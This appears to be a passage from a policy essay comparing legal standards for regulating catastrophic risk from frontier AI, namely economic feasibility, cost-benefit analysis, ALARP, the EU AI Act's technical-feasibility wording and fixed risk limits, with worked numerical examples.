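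Anthropic's condition for pausing does not make clear which foreign developers would also have to pause. If a Chinese company six months behind counts as "near the frontier", the condition requires that company to pause too, and an American regulator has no power to inspect its data centers. If only the leaders count, a pause by the American companies might be enough. A regulator assessing how much a pause would cost Anthropic should ask the company which it means.

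## Is feasibility the right standard for catastrophic risk?

Feasibility alone is not the right standard for catastrophic risk. An economic feasibility test shows how much protection an industry can pay for, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Legal scholars disagree about whether the test makes sense even for ordinary industrial hazards, and several of their arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to an AI system that could kill thousands of people at once.

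### Too strict for some industries, too lenient for others

Masur and Posner call feasibility analysis "conceptually confused and economically incoherent". *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman 2016) quotes their main complaints. They say the test is too strict when the regulator must adopt a rule because it would close no plants, even though it costs consumers a great deal and reduces risk very little. They say it is too lenient when it keeps open an industry so dangerous that it ought to close. A prosperous industry may therefore get more regulation than its danger justifies, and a struggling industry may get less.

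Driesen replies that Masur and Posner assume their conclusion, that cost-benefit analysis is the better test, when they define too much regulation as regulation whose costs exceed its benefits. This is a fair answer to the complaint that feasibility tests regulate too much, but not to the complaint that they regulate too little. Someone who rejects cost-benefit analysis because safety should come first would also object to a regulator who tolerated a deadly industry because it was poor. Driesen shares some of this concern and notes that Congress can require stricter regulation of particular substances.

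He answers the charge that the standard is too strict with his television example, in which a large total cost hardly matters because each buyer pays only a few dollars. He allows that a small price rise for a life-saving medicine could kill a poor patient, but thinks health insurance and other aid should prevent that. A bigger weakness is that costs add up. A hundred rules that each cost a household 10 dollars would together cost it 1,000 dollars. In AI, the scarce resource may also be people rather than money. A rule that required 200 security engineers and achieved little could take them away from work that reduced risk more, even if customers never noticed the price.

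Driesen also argues that cost-benefit analysis often can't determine what a regulator should do. OSHA's first proposed chromium limit had estimated costs of about $560 million and estimated benefits of between $53 million and $1.4 billion. Part of that spread came from uncertainty about the health risk, and part from whether OSHA discounted future costs and benefits at 3 or 7 percent a year. An agency also has to put a dollar value on a life, and Driesen notes that it could justify $2.6 million with wage studies of non-union workers or $42.3 million with studies of unionized women.

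By contrast, he says, the feasibility analysis pointed clearly to a limit of 5 micrograms, because OSHA had concluded that anything stricter would threaten the survival of at least one industry. But the answer was clear partly because the test leaves out how much good a limit does. When estimates of a rule's benefits vary widely, officials can at least see that nobody knows whether the rule is worth its cost. Feasibility estimates can be just as uncertain, as the tenfold disagreement over the silica rule showed.

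The test also becomes vague once a regulator expects some closures. When EPA regulated 158 paper mills, it rejected options that it expected to close four or nine mills and chose one that it expected to close two. Driesen agrees that the choice took judgment. He suggests that a legislature could set a figure, such as 10 percent of plants, which would be no more arbitrary than a speed limit. With five frontier developers, one closure would be 20 percent, so a 10 percent rule would rule out any regulation that was expected to close even one.

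### Do lost jobs still matter?

Driesen would have regulators stop short of causing widespread closures mainly because closures harm workers. People who lose their jobs also lose colleagues and a sense of control over their lives, and he cites studies that found them less happy even after they found new work. Masur and Posner think the harm is temporary, and point out that a company may move its workers to another plant. Driesen answers that some workers can't move, and that plant closures accounted for nearly half of job losses among long-term employees in the years before he wrote.

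Masur and Posner add that a cost-benefit analysis could count the hardship of unemployment. Driesen replies that the analyst would then have to predict closures, which is feasibility analysis. He is right that the analyst would need those predictions, but they would not have to decide the outcome. A regulator could count 10,000 lost jobs as a serious harm and still conclude that a rule was justified.

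This part of Driesen's case applies poorly to AI because most researchers could soon find another job. Construction workers and data-center staff might suffer more than researchers, so a regulator should count them too. Investors could lose enormous sums, but many hold shares in other companies, and their losses are not Driesen's concern. If AI replaces workers, a rule that slowed it might even save jobs elsewhere.

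His argument about widely spread costs applies much better to AI, since a developer with millions of customers can charge each of them a little more for security. His reasoning therefore supports strict rules for AI but gives regulators less reason to stop tightening them when companies begin to close. His other concern, that closures can weaken competition, is more serious in an industry of five companies, but it would be hard to argue that a less competitive market is as bad as many deaths.

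Driesen also relies on the fact that most kinds of pollution come from many industries. If one industry can't afford to clean up, regulators can often compensate by being stricter with the others. But a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, and stricter rules for its developer's rivals wouldn't prevent it.

### The moral case for going beyond cost-benefit analysis

Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, defends the feasibility test on moral grounds. A person may sensibly accept a small risk of death to get something they want. Keating argues that cost-benefit analysis wrongly treats society as one such person, when some people profit from a risk and others die from it. He also thinks avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits, because death and disability take away abilities people need for almost anything they might want to do, and few benefits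 add as much to a life as these harms take away. He concludes that regulators should reduce grave risks as far as they can without ending the activity, even if the last dollar spent prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm.

Waisman reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from fairness. He estimates that OSHA's decision to set the chromium limit at 5 micrograms instead of 10 gave each worker extra safety worth more than $4,000 and cost each consumer less than $100. He thinks this justified the stricter limit even if the total cost exceeded the total benefit. Masur and Posner are therefore wrong that the feasibility test has no moral basis, at least when it is used to justify stricter limits than cost-benefit analysis would.

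The test is harder to defend as a reason to stop requiring further reductions in risk. Waisman thinks regulators should stop at the point of feasibility only if the industry, at that point, still does more good than harm overall. Keating compares what society would lose by eliminating a risk with the harm the risk would do. He argues that in a rich country, bigger harvests cannot justify a significant risk of disease from pesticides, so the law rightly requires a safe level whatever the cost. In a country so poor that smaller harvests meant hunger, the two losses would be comparable. When they are, Keating thinks the regulator should require only feasible reductions.

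On Keating's argument, the right standard for frontier AI depends on what people would lose without the next model. The argument supports a fixed level of safety that developers must meet or stop if people would lose mainly cheaper software, and a feasibility test if they would lose cures for common diseases. The regulator should count only what the next model would add, because people could often keep using the older models.

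### When the remaining risk is too high

A feasibility test rests on the assumption that the activity should continue. Suppose the most effective safeguards developers could afford would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Regulators applying the test could not require anything more, even if a 1 in 1,000 chance was still far too high. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) make the same point about technical limits in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. They argue that an AI system should not be used if its remaining risks are intolerable compared with its benefits, even if the developer has reduced those risks as far as it can.

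The workplace version of the test could also miss a catastrophic risk because OSHA must first show that a risk is significant, and it measures this for each exposed worker. If an AI system had a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 100,000 people in a country of 330 million, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year. But the risk to any one person over 45 years would be about 1 in 7,000, well below the 1 in 1,000 that the U.S. Supreme Court has used as a benchmark. A regulator who copied OSHA's method might therefore never consider what developers could afford.

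### Cost-benefit analysis of AI rules

American agencies generally have to prepare a cost-benefit analysis for their largest rules, and a White House office reviews it. Some people who want strict AI rules worry that this process would weaken the rules. An agency can estimate the sales lost to a delayed release, but nobody has good data on how often a safety test prevents a catastrophe.

The history of asbestos regulation gives this worry some support. EPA tried to phase out most asbestos products, at a cost of roughly $2 million to $4 million per life saved. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit overturned the rule, partly because the cost for asbestos pipe was $43 million to $76 million per life saved. Driesen reports that EPA then largely gave up using its main power over toxic substances. Masur and Posner (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, note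 that nearly all scholars who have written about the case condemn it, along with a similar decision on a financial rule. They expect courts to review more cost-benefit analyses.

Most rules fare better in court than the asbestos ban did. Agencies can describe in words any benefits they can't price, and courts usually accept a debatable assumption if the agency explains it. Cass Sunstein, who used to run the White House office that reviews agencies' cost-benefit analyses, has speculated that courts would uphold even a $600 million rule against financial crises if the agency gave no figure for its benefits.

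An agency can also calculate how much a rule would have to reduce a risk to be worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, the accident would do $1 trillion of harm, so the rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least 0.2 percentage points. If the accident would kill 10 million people, a reduction of 0.002 percentage points is enough. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify very strict rules when the potential harm is large enough. But opponents can dismiss any such probability as a guess, and supporters can choose a death toll that would justify almost any rule.

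### Gross disproportion

The British ALARP standard gives safety more weight. Its leading case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal said that a mine owner had to compare the risk with the money, time or trouble needed to prevent it. To justify not taking a precaution, the owner had to prove that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

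That burden of proof would make a large difference in AI. Under cost-benefit analysis, an agency that can't estimate a risk may struggle to justify its rule, whereas under ALARP a developer that can't estimate the risk may struggle to justify leaving out a safeguard. It makes sense for the developer to bear the burden because it usually knows its own model best. The developer also couldn't leave out a safeguard on the grounds that it can't afford it, since HSE disregards a company's finances.

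However, the standard doesn't specify how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. ALARP also can't stop an activity if every further precaution would cost far too much for what it achieved. HSE therefore combines ALARP with an upper limit, above which it treats risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommend a related approach for AI systems that threaten safety or fundamental rights. They borrow four considerations from negligence law: how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost, and how much those precautions would reduce the system's usefulness. Their approach is more even-handed than ALARP because it aims to avoid obvious disproportion in either direction.

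### "As far as technically feasible"

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote during negotiations over the EU AI Act. The European Commission had proposed that developers of high-risk systems reduce risks "as far as possible", apparently without regard to cost. The wording came from medical-device law, where the Commission had objected to an international standard that let manufacturers reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

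The rule worked poorly for medical devices. The bodies that certify them complained of uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". One article on the changes told manufacturers to put any consideration of the economic impact of risk in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think AI developers would do the same, because a developer can always add one more safeguard and no company is likely to ignore cost completely. They would rather have developers weigh costs openly, where a regulator can check the reasoning.

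For the EU AI Act, the European Parliament proposed reducing risks "as far as technically feasible", until the remaining risk could reasonably be judged acceptable. The final act, adopted in 2024, keeps that phrase and requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". These requirements cover high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and the act has different rules for general-purpose models.

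The phrase concerns technology, not money, so a poor developer has to do as much as a rich one. Unlike an economic feasibility test, the separate requirement of acceptable risk also lets a regulator reject a system that nobody can make safe enough. But how strict the phrase is in practice depends on who decides what is feasible. Under medical-device law, a manufacturer can show that it has done enough by following the "state of the art", which seems to mean roughly what good companies already do. If regulators read the phrase that way in frontier AI, five developers could largely set their own standard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and the people affected to take part in these judgments.

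### Fixed limits on risk

A fixed limit requires developers to keep risk below a set level, whatever the cost. Keating's example is a Clean Air Act provision that aims to keep the added lifetime risk of cancer below one in a million for the person most exposed to a factory's emissions. He suggests that people can reasonably ignore a risk that small, since their yearly chance of dying in a car accident is about 1 in 9,160. He doesn't recommend a limit of zero, because almost everything people do creates some risk.

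The same limit would be demanding for AI. If an accident would kill 100,000 people in a country of 330 million, a lifetime risk limit of one in a million for each person would allow the accident a yearly probability of at most about 1 in 21,000. If it would kill everyone, the maximum yearly probability would be 1 in 70 million.

No developer could show directly that it had met such a limit. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the yearly chance of an accident was below 1 in 21,000, it would need about 63,000 years without one. It would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack. Stelling and colleagues found that developers have also been slow to say how much risk they would accept.

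A regulator could base the limit on something it can measure, for instance by forbidding the release of any model that helps untrained volunteers complete the main steps of making a dangerous virus. Such a limit would be easier to enforce, but the regulator would still have to judge how closely the test result tracked the danger to the public.

### One risk, different verdicts

An invented example shows how much the verdicts of these standards can differ. Suppose an AI accident would kill 100,000 people, and safeguards costing the industry $2 billion a year would make it a tenth as likely. The regulator values a life at $10 million and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit. A fixed limit would allow a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows how likely the accident is, so the table gives each standard's verdict for three estimates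 of the risk without the safeguards.

| | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lives saved each year | $9 billion | $900 million | $90 million |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Require | Reject | Reject |
| ALARP | Require | Require | Reject |
| Economic feasibility, if the industry can pay | Require | Require | Require |
| Economic feasibility, if it can't | Reject | Reject | Reject |
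| As far as technically feasible | Require | Require | Require |
| Fixed limit | Stop the activity | Stop the activity | Require |

If the regulator considers a risk significant, the result of the feasibility test depends entirely on the industry's finances. Even a hundredfold increase in the danger wouldn't change the result. This is an advantage when nobody can estimate the danger, because disputes about probabilities can't delay the rule, but it is a serious defect when the danger is large and the industry is poor.

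Only the fixed limit stops the activity in this example, but cost-benefit analysis could also stop it if the potential harm were much greater. If the accident would kill a billion people and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year even with the safeguards, the average harm would be $10 trillion a year. Few would claim that frontier AI is worth that much. Keating ranks cost-benefit analysis as normally the most lenient of his three standards, but it could be stricter than feasibility for the largest catastrophes.

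The main objection to stopping is that strict rules can also cause deaths. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the AI systems with the greatest social value, such as those that help hospitals decide whom to treat first, may also pose the highest risks, because people use them where the stakes are high. Suppose that in the middle column, frontier models would save 500 lives a year through better diagnosis. With the safeguards in place, the accident would cause an average of ten deaths a year. The fixed limit would still stop the activity, so on average about 490 more people would die each year.

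That calculation changes if older models could provide most of the same benefit. If they saved 495 of the 500 patients, stopping would lead to five deaths a year and prevent ten. Developers therefore need to show what a new model adds, as well as what AI can do in general.

Averages also leave out some of the reasons a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths. A disaster that killed 100,000 people at once could overwhelm hospitals and governments, and a larger one might be impossible to recover from. A regulator that stops development too early can reverse the decision when someone invents a better safeguard, although that won't help patients who died in the meantime.
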